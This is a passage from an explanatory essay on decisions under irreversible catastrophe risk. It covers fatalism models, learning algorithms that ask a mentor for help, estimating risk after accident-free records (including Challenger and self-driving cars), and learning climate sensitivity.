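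If v is 1, each unit adds at most 0.67 to the expected loss, which is less than its benefit, so retreat is never worthwhile, even when catastrophe is certain. A planner with no legacy should stop at 6, but one whose legacy is still 50% when she stops should go to 6.7. In this version of the model, a planner with a high enough initial legacy goes on without limit and makes the catastrophe certain.

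Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and show that it can be rational, but their result rests on strong assumptions. In their model, a lower level can reduce the damage but can't postpone the catastrophe, and they chose a constant-rate delay because it keeps the mathematics manageable. If retreating could also postpone the catastrophe, fatalism would be harder to justify. Anyone who argues that it is already too late to hold back should have to show that holding back would do little to limit the harm.

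In their simulated epidemic, a planner who cares mainly about deaths, and who starts when infections are already high, imposes a complete lockdown to limit the damage in case the health system has already begun to collapse. She relaxes it as time passes and no collapse appears. She could have set the whole schedule on the first day, because the only thing she learns along the way is that no collapse has happened yet.

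### Gradual feedback from steps nobody can take back

People can learn a great deal from irreversible steps if each step risks only a small part of the whole. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, model people who choose when to adopt a technology and can never give it up. Everyone who has adopted it keeps producing evidence, so learning continues even when adoption pauses. In the threshold problem without warnings, by contrast, the planner learned nothing by pausing.

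A planner who cares about everyone has a reason to speed up adoption, because those who choose later will learn from it sooner, and a reason to delay it, because the next group can then choose with better evidence. Laiho and colleagues prove that learning raises the best level of adoption when people are pessimistic about the technology and lowers it when they are optimistic. At the start, many people can still benefit from the evidence a few adopters would produce. Later, the planner does better to wait before committing more people, because plenty of evidence is already arriving.

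People who decide for themselves free-ride on one another's experience and wait too long. In one of the paper's numerical examples, adopting the technology loses 0.5 if it is bad, and if it is good, gains nearly 1 for the keenest person and nearly nothing for the least keen. Once half the population has adopted, the next person would adopt at a 50% chance that the technology is good if there were nothing to learn. Because she can watch the others, under the paper's formula she waits until the chance reaches 92%.

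*An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion for a single investor who learns faster the more she has invested. She should invest gradually if the speed of learning rises with investment in certain ways.

Neither model justifies taking gradual steps towards a catastrophe. In Laiho and colleagues' model, a bad technology harms only those who adopted it, and everyone else can still refuse it. Slowing down helps because evidence from past steps keeps arriving while the planner can still withhold further steps. If one adopter's failure could ruin the whole population, the planner would again face the problem of the unknown threshold.

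### Learning algorithms and mistakes that nobody can repair

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design programs that learn by trial and error. The usual guarantee is only that average regret per round, the shortfall against a good policy, approaches zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this allows any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rarer. A program that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an error rate of 1%, but if each mistake carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.6%.

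Guarantees of this kind therefore assume that mistakes are recoverable. Some assume that actions have no lasting effect, and others assume that someone resets the program after each episode. If mistakes can be permanent, a program that can learn only by trying things can't tell whether an untried action is harmless or fatal, so researchers have to give it some other source of information.

One source is a policy the designers already know to be safe. Plaut and colleagues describe two algorithms that are guaranteed to respect safety limits that they aren't given at the outset. The guarantees require the designers to supply a policy that meets those limits by a margin, reset the program periodically, and give it a measure of how unsafe each action was. Designers can do this for a robot in a test cell, but they can't reset a city after an accident.

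*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a program that acts cautiously on a prior. The program keeps a probability for each of many models of the world. It collects the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 99%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. When that result looks too poor, or a mentor seems likely to do much better, the program lets the mentor choose.

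For any event that has never happened, the safety argument uses a copy of the true model in which that event would end all reward forever. The two models predict exactly the same observations until the event happens, so no amount of safe experience can provide evidence against the copy. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the collection, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The program will then choose something else or ask the mentor, even if the designers can't describe the event they fear.

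Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance that the program ever causes such an event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 keeps that chance to at most 1%. They also prove that the program eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero.

The method has considerable drawbacks. The calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the set must include the true model. The performance results don't cover how long the program takes to match the mentor. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

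Plaut and colleagues avoid the prior and rely more on the mentor. Their program never observes how risky its actions were. It learns only what the mentor would do, and only when it asks. They first prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any program that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The program has to guess in too many kinds of situation where it has never seen the mentor act.

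Better results are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a program could learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their program mostly follows a standard learning method, but it asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of rounds grows, the total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor throughout, approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the program asks for help.

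Both can fall slowly when situations have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for a million rounds allows the program to ask questions in about 10% of them if one number describes each situation, and in about 72% if ten numbers do. The program is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

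### Telling a survivable trial from a bet on the whole future

Before taking a step, the decider should ask who would still have a choice to make after its worst result. If people beyond the reach of the damage could use the lesson, the trial is survivable for them, as it was for the company with ten plants. If nobody could, she needs a yes to every one of these questions:

- Can she name a warning that would come before the catastrophe, and does she have evidence that both have the same cause?
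- Is each step smaller than the margin at which the warning appears?
- Could people notice the warning, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes permanent?
- Would the warning from one step arrive before she takes the next, even if the effects are slow?
- Will the people in charge really stop when they see it?

If any answer is no, the step puts the whole future at risk, even if she divides it into smaller steps. She should compare the total risk of all the steps up to the level where she means to stop, including any harm that may already be under way, with the danger of staying where she is.

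Such a bet can still be right. A patient who has a 40% chance of dying without an operation may sensibly accept one that kills 10% of patients and cures the rest. If he dies during the operation, the surgeon may learn something, but the patient will have no later choices that the lesson could improve, so he should give it no weight in judging his own chances.

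## Inferring the next step's risk from a record without catastrophe

People often justify another risky step by pointing out that nothing went wrong on the earlier ones. A surgeon may have done 20 operations without a death, or a company may have run a process for years without an explosion. Such a record is evidence of safety, but with no failures to count, any estimate of the remaining risk depends heavily on how similar the trials were and on what people knew before they started.

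### Twenty safe trials

Suppose that each of n trials carries the same risk p of catastrophe, and that no trial affects another. The chance that all of them end safely is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, an analyst looks for the risk at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After 20 trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when the number of trials, n, is large, a result called the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to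 12 in 100, so Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature to recommend an operation based on one such series.

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the next trial is to fail after n safe ones. He started from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over this prior, the chance of n safe trials in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next trial is safe, so the chance that it fails is 1/(n + 2). After 20 safe trials, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

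Laplace's figure is lower because it averages over all the values p could still have, while the rule of three gives a value near the top of that range. The choice between Bayesian and classical statistics explains little of the difference. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a 95% bound of 13.3% after 20 safe trials under Laplace's own prior.

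Someone deciding whether to make one more trial needs the average of the possible risks, because that average is her chance of catastrophe. For a longer plan, she needs the whole distribution of possible risks. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance of at least one failure in the next 20 trials is 20/41, or 49%. Treating each trial as a fresh 4.5% risk would give 61%, because it ignores what she would learn from each further safe trial.

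Using the upper bound can be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If her doctors had used the rule of three's bound as the false-alarm rate, they would have estimated her chance of being ill at under 2%. With the average rate, which also drew on expert knowledge of the test, the estimate was over 5%.

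### What people knew beforehand

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but it keeps much of its influence when those data include no failures. In Winkler and colleagues' main example, radiologists know that an old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction.

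| Method | Upper bound on the risk | Risk to the next patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three and Laplace's rule | 1.8% | 0.59% |
| Prior based on the old agent | 0.11% | 0.022% |

The new agent might be 12 times as dangerous as the old one by the first figure, but it is about seven times safer by the last. Winkler and colleagues prefer the second row because a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that most patients will react badly, which no radiologist would believe.

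Their own prior also needs checking. They chose it to match the old agent's average risk and to give a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as dangerous. But the curve they fitted to those two figures also implies about a two-thirds chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million. Few doctors would be that confident about a drug they had never used. This heavy weight on very low risks explains how 167 safe patients could lower the estimate so far.

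### When each step is riskier than the last

Both formulas assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, but someone scaling up a process does something new each time. Suppose that the hazard, h, doubles at every step. A probability can't keep doubling past 100%, so h is a rate, defined so that the chance of getting through the next step safely, given no catastrophe so far, is e^(−h). When h is small, it almost equals the chance of catastrophe in that step.

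If the first step has rate h, the first 20 steps have rates h, 2h, 4h and so on, which add up to (2²⁰ − 1)h. The chance of getting through all of them is 5% when

(2²⁰ − 1)h = 3

The rate for the next step is 2²⁰h, which is also 3 to within about one part in a million. The 95% bound on the chance of catastrophe in the 21st step is therefore 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Twenty safe steps give little reassurance because the next step is slightly more dangerous than all of them combined.

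A forecast can differ from this bound because it can use information from outside the record. Someone with good reason to think that the first step had a one in a billion chance of catastrophe would estimate the risk of the 21st at about 0.1%. Her confidence would come from that reason, because the 20 safe steps would hardly have changed her estimate.

If the hazard is multiplied by r at each step, the bound on the next rate is 3(r − 1)/(1 − r^(−n)). The table shows the chance of catastrophe that corresponds to this bound.

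| Change in hazard at each step | Bound after 20 safe steps | Bound after 100 safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 4% | Under 0.001% |
| Stays the same | 14% | 3% |
| Rises by 10% | 30% | 26% |
| Doubles | 95% | 95% |

When the hazard rises by 10% a step, 80 more safe steps barely lower the bound. The assumption about how one step relates to the next does most of the work, and nobody can check it from the clean record alone, because every row fits 20 safe steps if the first one was safe enough. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of what could cause a failure or measurements of strain as the steps get larger. (An unknown threshold is another such assumption, under which each safe step makes the next one of the same size more dangerous.)

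### The limits of testing

Even when every trial is comparable, the amount of testing needed to establish a very low risk can be impossible. Aviation authorities want critical systems on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. That is not an extravagant demand, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how engineers could know that software meets it. If they start out ignorant of the failure rate and see the software run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

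t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. To say that it would probably run for a billion hours, engineers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, which would take 114,000 years on one machine or more than 11 years on 10,000 machines.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability slowly because testers tend to meet the most troublesome faults first. In the tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7 times between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the hours before a repair to the hours after it.

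Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for confidence, including mathematical proofs, backup versions written by separate teams, and the past success of a development method. If a method has produced five sufficiently reliable products out of five, Laplace's rule still gives a one in seven chance that the next won't be reliable enough. Combining these sources of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Engineers may well build software that meets the target, but they wouldn't know until people had used it for a very long time.

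Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Regulators sometimes approve systems without proof of their reliability. According to *design for validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although its head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

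Self-driving cars pose the same problem on public roads. American traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra (2016) calculates in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 10,000 would take six weeks. Kalra and Paddock (2016) conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release. The test would also usually reject a car that was twice as safe as a human driver, because such a car would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death.

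### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues later helped develop conservative Bayesian inference as a partial answer to this problem. An assessor states only the prior belief she can defend. An analyst then uses the prior that gives the least reassuring answer among all those that fit her statement.

Suppose design evidence makes her 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, the rate is exactly a tenth with probability 90%, and just above the human rate with probability 10%. Let x be the number of deaths expected from human drivers over the distance the car has covered. If it has caused none, the odds that it is at least as safe as a human driver are

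9 × e^(−0.1x) / e^(−x) = 9e^(0.9x)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, when x is 0.83, which takes 76 million miles instead of the 275 million that the rule of three requires. If she had started only 50% confident, she would need 300 million miles, more than under the rule of three. The method is useful to someone who already has good evidence about the design, and it requires her to state how much she relies on that evidence.

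Researchers can also count events that are less serious and more common than deaths. Peter Bishop (2016), a software safety specialist, suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and air bags would still protect people in a driverless car. He estimated that a million miles would then be enough, or 10,000 miles for each of 100 cars.

More recent work relies mostly on such events. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human against benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. They reported in 2025 that crashes causing serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so counting deaths would have shown very little. The comparison comes from the company itself, and it supports a claim about deaths only if the self-driving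 cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes of the same recorded severity. It is also weaker evidence about motorways, or about software Waymo introduced later.

### Near misses and the *Challenger* disaster

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Based on those flights alone, Laplace's rule would have given the next launch a 3.8% risk, with an upper bound of 12%. But the record also included near misses. In seven of the 23 flights for which engineers had data, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the main joints of the booster rockets.

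The rings were damaged in all four launches below 66°F and in only three of the 19 warmer ones. On the evening before the launch, with near-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers and managers discussed the flights that had damage but didn't compare them with the 16 that had none, and so missed the pattern. With the advantage of knowing which part had failed, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 flights to estimate at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

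A damaged ring that still seals the joint could mean that the design is faulty or that it can withstand damage. NASA took the second view, and argued that because a ring had worn through only a third of its radius, there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman rejected this in his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. The designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so erosion showed that they didn't understand the joint. He compared repeated launches to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot doesn't make the second any safer.

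Feynman also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The flight record gave little reason to prefer either estimate, because 24 safe flights are only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way engineers came to accept damage that the shuttle's design did not allow for. They found the damage, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, they treated that amount of damage as normal, and only something worse would have alarmed them.

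Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures and believed that the seals were safe, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule. If she is right, having honest managers is not enough protection. A better protection is to write down before each step how much damage would stop the next one, and to require anyone who wants to relax that limit to explain why the damage can't go further.

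### Records that nobody survives to read

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people who study their own species' past will always find that it survived, however dangerous that past was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads us to underestimate the risk of disasters such as the largest volcanic eruptions.

In their simplest example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share that include an eruption is

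(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors who put the chance of an eruption at one in 11 would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about the probability of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but objects that survival is evidence about the risk. Suppose people look back over 11 such periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

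| Evidence | Its chance if the risk is one in two | Its chance if the risk is one in 11 | Which risk it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | One in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% | One in two, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | One in 11, by 72 to 1 |

In Thomas's reading, Ćirković and colleagues consider the second row but neglect the first. How deadly eruptions are doesn't affect the combined result, which would be 72 to 1 even if they were harmless. So the observed frequency is a reasonable guide, provided the record is long enough.

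Thomas supports this by imagining Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She could estimate the risk from Earth's record as she would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record, and Thomas sees no reason why knowing that he is Jack should change his estimate. Thomas admits that his argument takes a contentious step when it applies ordinary reasoning about chance to events that affect how many people exist. Philosophers disagree about when that is legitimate, but anyone who rejects the step has to explain why Jack and Jill should draw different conclusions from the same facts.

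Even on Thomas's view, a long record is evidence only about the hazards that were present. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is one in 100 million a year than if it is seven in 100,000. But that survival doesn't show that a technology invented last year is safe.

Survivorship bias is a serious problem when somebody chooses a record because it is clean. Suppose that 1,000 companies adopt a process that has a 20% chance each year of destroying the company using it. After 20 years, about 12 will survive, all with perfect records. A salesman could show a customer one of these records whether or not the process was safe, so it should not reassure her. If she had picked a company at random at the start and watched it for 20 years, the same record would be strong evidence of safety.

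### Questioning a safe record

Someone who hears of 20 safe trials can start with the 14% bound and ask what would change it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The table includes other questions and covers each answer separately.

| Question | Example of an answer | Upper bound on the risk |
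|---|---|---|
| How many trials have there been since the last important change? | Five | 45% |
| Would people have noticed a failure by now? | Only half the time | 28% |
| How many of the trials were really independent? | Four, because the rest repeated them under identical conditions | 53% |
| How does the next step differ from the earlier ones? | The hazard rises by 10% at each step | 30% |
| Who chose this record, and from how many? | The seller, from all the clean ones | None below 100% |
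| How many more trials will there be? | Twenty, with the same risk each time | 95% for at least one failure |

She should also ask what nearly went wrong and whether anyone decided in advance what would make them stop. If the person citing the record claims a risk far below 3/n, she should ask what other evidence he has, because the safe trials alone can't support that figure.

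## Worked case: learning how sensitive the climate is

People have only one climate, and they cannot restart it. They have raised the concentration of carbon dioxide by burning fossil fuels, and the planet has warmed. How much further it warms depends largely on its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average temperature if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, use a common estimate of damages in which warming of 4.5°C costs the world economy seven times as much as warming of 1.5°C, so a planner deciding how fast to cut emissions has good reason to want a precise estimate of the sensitivity.

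Economists study that decision with integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. In the best known, William Nordhaus's DICE, production causes emissions, emissions accumulate in the air, and the resulting warming reduces later production. The planner chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews how economists now build uncertainty and learning into these models.

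### An experiment nobody designed

Sensitivity is hard to estimate because warming sets off feedbacks, which Jensen and Traeger (2021) describe in *Pricing Climate Risk*. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, and clouds change too. The full response takes decades to centuries, so scientists can't measure the sensitivity directly from current temperatures.

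Emissions are therefore an unintended experiment with slow and noisy results. The average temperature varies from year to year, and a stronger warming trend is easier to detect against that variation. *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (Kelly and Kolstad, 1999) proves that stricter climate policy slows learning for this reason. *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* (Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, 2021) finds the same drawback in cooling the planet artificially, because a smaller change in temperature is harder to distinguish from the yearly variation.

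### One temperature reading a year

Kelly and Kolstad's planner doesn't know the ocean's heat capacity, which affects how quickly the air warms. Later papers often describe the unknown as climate sensitivity. Each year she chooses emissions, observes the global temperature, compares it with what she expected, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule. She takes about 90 years to learn the true value.

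Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, apply the same method to sensitivity. Let T be warming since pre-industrial times and M the concentration of greenhouse gases relative to its pre-industrial level. Then

T(this year) = β × T(last year) + 0.966 × log₂ M + weather

where the weather term has a standard deviation of 0.11°C. The planner knows everything except β, the strength of the feedbacks. If M stays at 2, warming settles at

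sensitivity = 0.966 / (1 − β)

Her prior for β is normal, with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.13, which puts her central estimate of sensitivity at 2.76°C.

In 2005, where the model starts, T is 0.73 and M is 1.36, so she expects 0.90°C the next year. Suppose the thermometer shows 1.00°C. Part of the surprise may be weather, so she raises her estimate of β only to 0.71. That still moves her estimate of sensitivity from 2.8°C to 3.3°C after a single warm year. The variance of her belief about β becomes

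1 / (1/variance before + T²/0.11²)

As with the doctor's dose, doubling the warming makes each year's reading four times as informative. To estimate the sensitivity to within about 5%, she needs to reduce the standard deviation for β to about 0.01. That would take 120 years if warming stayed at 1°C and 30 years if it stayed at 2°C.

In Kelly and Tan's simulations, where warming changes over time, learning to that precision takes 64 years if the true sensitivity is 2.76°C and 106 years if it is 5°C. The average over the prior is 80 years in the paper's text and 85 in its table.

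Ruling out very high values is much quicker. A planner who wants to reject a sensitivity 1.5°C above the truth with 99% confidence needs about nine years on average. If the true sensitivity is 2.76°C and warming is 1°C, a sensitivity of 4.26°C implies a temperature next year that is 0.12°C higher than the true value implies, slightly more than the usual size of the weather term. A sensitivity of 2.90°C raises the expected temperature by only 0.017°C, so she would need about 50 times as many readings to rule it out with the same confidence.

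### A second unknown

These times assume that she knows every other number in the equation. When Leach (2007) made two of those other numbers uncertain in *The climate change learning curve*, learning slowed almost to a stop. It could take thousands of years, according to the abstract of the working-paper version.

In such a model, a decade may be warm because greenhouse gases have a strong direct effect, or because their effect is weak but lasts longer. In Kelly and Tan's equation, we can treat the 0.966 as uncertain too and compare two possible climates.

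| | Climate A | Climate B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of last year's warming that persists (β) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Direct effect of a doubling in the first year | 0.966°C | 0.633°C |
| Sensitivity | 2.8°C | 4.2°C |
| Prediction for the first year | 0.90°C | 0.90°C |
| Prediction for the second year, if M does not change and the first was right | 1.01°C | 1.04°C |

The planner can't tell them apart from the first year's reading, and in the second year the difference is less than a third of the usual variation in the weather. The difference grows if warming gets ahead of the concentration of gases, but as long as the two rise together, the readings don't help her much. An analyst has the same difficulty separating the effects of experience and time in a factory whose output has always grown steadily.

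The result depends on the assumption that she can learn both numbers only from the temperature record. If a physicist had measured one of them separately, her problem would be the easier one with one unknown.

### How learning changes the policy

A planner who expects to learn nothing must choose a policy she can accept whatever the climate's sensitivity is. If she expects to learn passively, she may cut emissions less now, because she can correct a mistake later. Active learning would give her another reason to emit more.

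Jensen and Traeger calculate the best policy for a planner whose prior for sensitivity is normal, with a mean and a variance of 3. In 2014 she should cut emissions by 17.8% from their level without climate policy, compared with 16% if she knew that the sensitivity was 3°C. Uncertainty also raises the carbon tax from $10.90 to $13.20 a tonne. The speed of learning has little effect on the best cut. It is 18% when temperatures are noisier, which slows learning, and 17.7% when they are so noisy that she learns very little from a century of readings.

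Jensen and Traeger conclude that neither waiting for better information nor emitting more to obtain it should change policy today. They didn't measure the two motives separately, but since both would normally favour higher emissions, one is unlikely to be offsetting a large effect of the other. Leach had suggested that a planner might cut emissions less to learn faster, but they found no sign of this in their model with one unknown.

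Kelly and Tan's prior gives a very different answer because it has a fat tail, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The tail comes from dividing by 1 − β. Sensitivity is 2.0°C if β is one standard deviation below its mean, 4.4°C if it is one above, and 10.7°C if it is two above. Their prior gives about a 2% chance of a sensitivity above 10°C, compared with about one in 40,000 under Jensen and Traeger's.

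| Belief about sensitivity | What the planner expects to learn | Emissions at the start, compared with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Jensen and Traeger) | A little, slowly | 2.0% lower |
| Normal (Jensen and Traeger) | More, faster | 1.9% lower |
| Fat-tailed (Kelly and Tan) | Nothing | 38% lower |
| Fat-tailed (Kelly and Tan) | A reading every year | 19% lower |

(The introduction to Jensen and Traeger's paper says that uncertainty lowers emissions by 15%, but their results show about 2%.)

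With a fat tail, the planner cuts emissions mainly as insurance against the worst cases. The prospect of learning halves that insurance because she expects to rule those cases out soon. Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, also find that learning lowers the optimal effort to cut emissions, and lowers it more when the tail matters more.

That doesn't mean she should emit in order to learn, because her emissions seem to have little effect on how fast she learns. In Kelly and Tan's sensitivity analysis, a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year instead of 5% emits about 40% less at the start. Five years later, she puts the chance of a sensitivity above 4.26°C at 1.4%, compared with 1.3% for the less patient planner. Almost all the evidence in those years comes from gases already in the air, so nearly all of the halving must reflect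 the planner's ability to adjust later.

Economists had disagreed about whether the planner could adjust in time. Martin Weitzman argued that the climate responds too slowly for later corrections to help much. Nordhaus thought that severe warming would become evident within 50 years, leaving time to act. Kelly and Tan agree with Nordhaus. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, their planner brings emissions to within about 1% of the right level in 17 years, then keeps them slightly below that level for a long time to make up for emitting too much early on.

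She corrects quickly because she acts on each new reading at once, which actual governments may not do. *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) simulates some policymakers who update their policies as estimates change and some who don't. A planner who expects her successors to ignore new evidence should insure more now, closer to the 38%.

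### Evidence that needs no extra warming

In these models the planner learns only from the yearly temperature, but climate scientists have other sources, such as past climates, which provide evidence without requiring more emissions. Suppose, in round figures, that the last ice age was 5°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, and that ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gases together reduced the energy the planet absorbed by 8 watts per square metre. Each watt then accounts for about 0.6°C, and the four watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce 2.5°C of warming. If the temperature might be off by 1°C and the energy by 2 watts, the answer could be anywhere from 1.6°C to 4°C, so one ice age can't determine how sensitive the climate is.

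Satellites supply another source by measuring how much radiation leaves the planet as its surface warms and cools from month to month. In process studies, researchers observe and simulate individual feedbacks, above all those from clouds. If three independent methods each left a standard deviation of 1°C, combining them would reduce it to 0.58°C. (Real methods share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller.)

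For a long time all this seemed to achieve little. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the sensitivity at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave the same range in 2013, but the estimates narrowed after that.

| Assessment | Range with about two chances in three | Wider range (about 90%) |
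|---|---|---|
| IPCC, fifth assessment (2013) | 1.5–4.5°C | Not given |
| Sherwood and colleagues (2020) | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC, sixth assessment (2021) | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

Steven Sherwood and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined evidence from past climates, the temperature record since the 19th century and studies of individual feedbacks. The IPCC's sixth assessment also relied on several kinds of evidence. Jensen and Traeger (2022) note in *Pricing an Unknown Climate* that these gave quite different results when taken one at a time. The temperature record reflects the effect of past emissions, so some of this is learning by acting. But people produced those emissions for other reasons, and most of the other evidence would have been available without any further warming.

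Newer studies still disagree, largely over how to read the ice age. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), Vincent Cooper and colleagues accounted for where ice-age cooling was strongest and found a two-in-three chance that sensitivity is between 2.4 and 3.5°C. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), James Hansen and colleagues estimated 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, because they think the ice age was colder than most other researchers do. Both groups made their estimates without waiting for more warming.

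An obvious objection to the economists' models is that they use this evidence only at the start. Kelly and Tan took their prior from a survey of physical climate models, but afterwards their planner learns only from observed temperatures. They reply that data must eventually confirm whatever research finds. That may be true of complete certainty, but a planner can set a carbon tax without it. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in their review of such models, *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, argue that better numerical methods will let the next generation of models represent more realistically how information about the climate arrives.

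Kelly and Tan's model seems to learn too fast, even though the omission alone would make the models learn too slowly. In their simulations with a true sensitivity of 2.76°C, the planner's 95% range by 2020 is 2.5–3.2°C. In 2021 the IPCC, with far more kinds of evidence, gave a 90% range more than four times as wide. A higher true sensitivity might explain part of the gap. But real scientists also have to estimate how much sunlight pollution has reflected and how much heat the ocean has taken up, and the planner doesn't. Their main model also has no slow-warming deep ocean. In it, if the concentration of greenhouse gases had stayed at its 2005 level, nearly 90% of the remaining warming would have arrived within five years. When Kelly and Tan add an ocean, rejecting very high values takes 16 years instead of nine, and learning the sensitivity precisely takes 111 years on average.

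If temperature measurements reveal the climate's sensitivity more slowly than the model assumes, a planner who halved the extra emissions cuts she would have made as insurance, because she expected to learn quickly, has cut emissions too little.

### The price of a clearer signal

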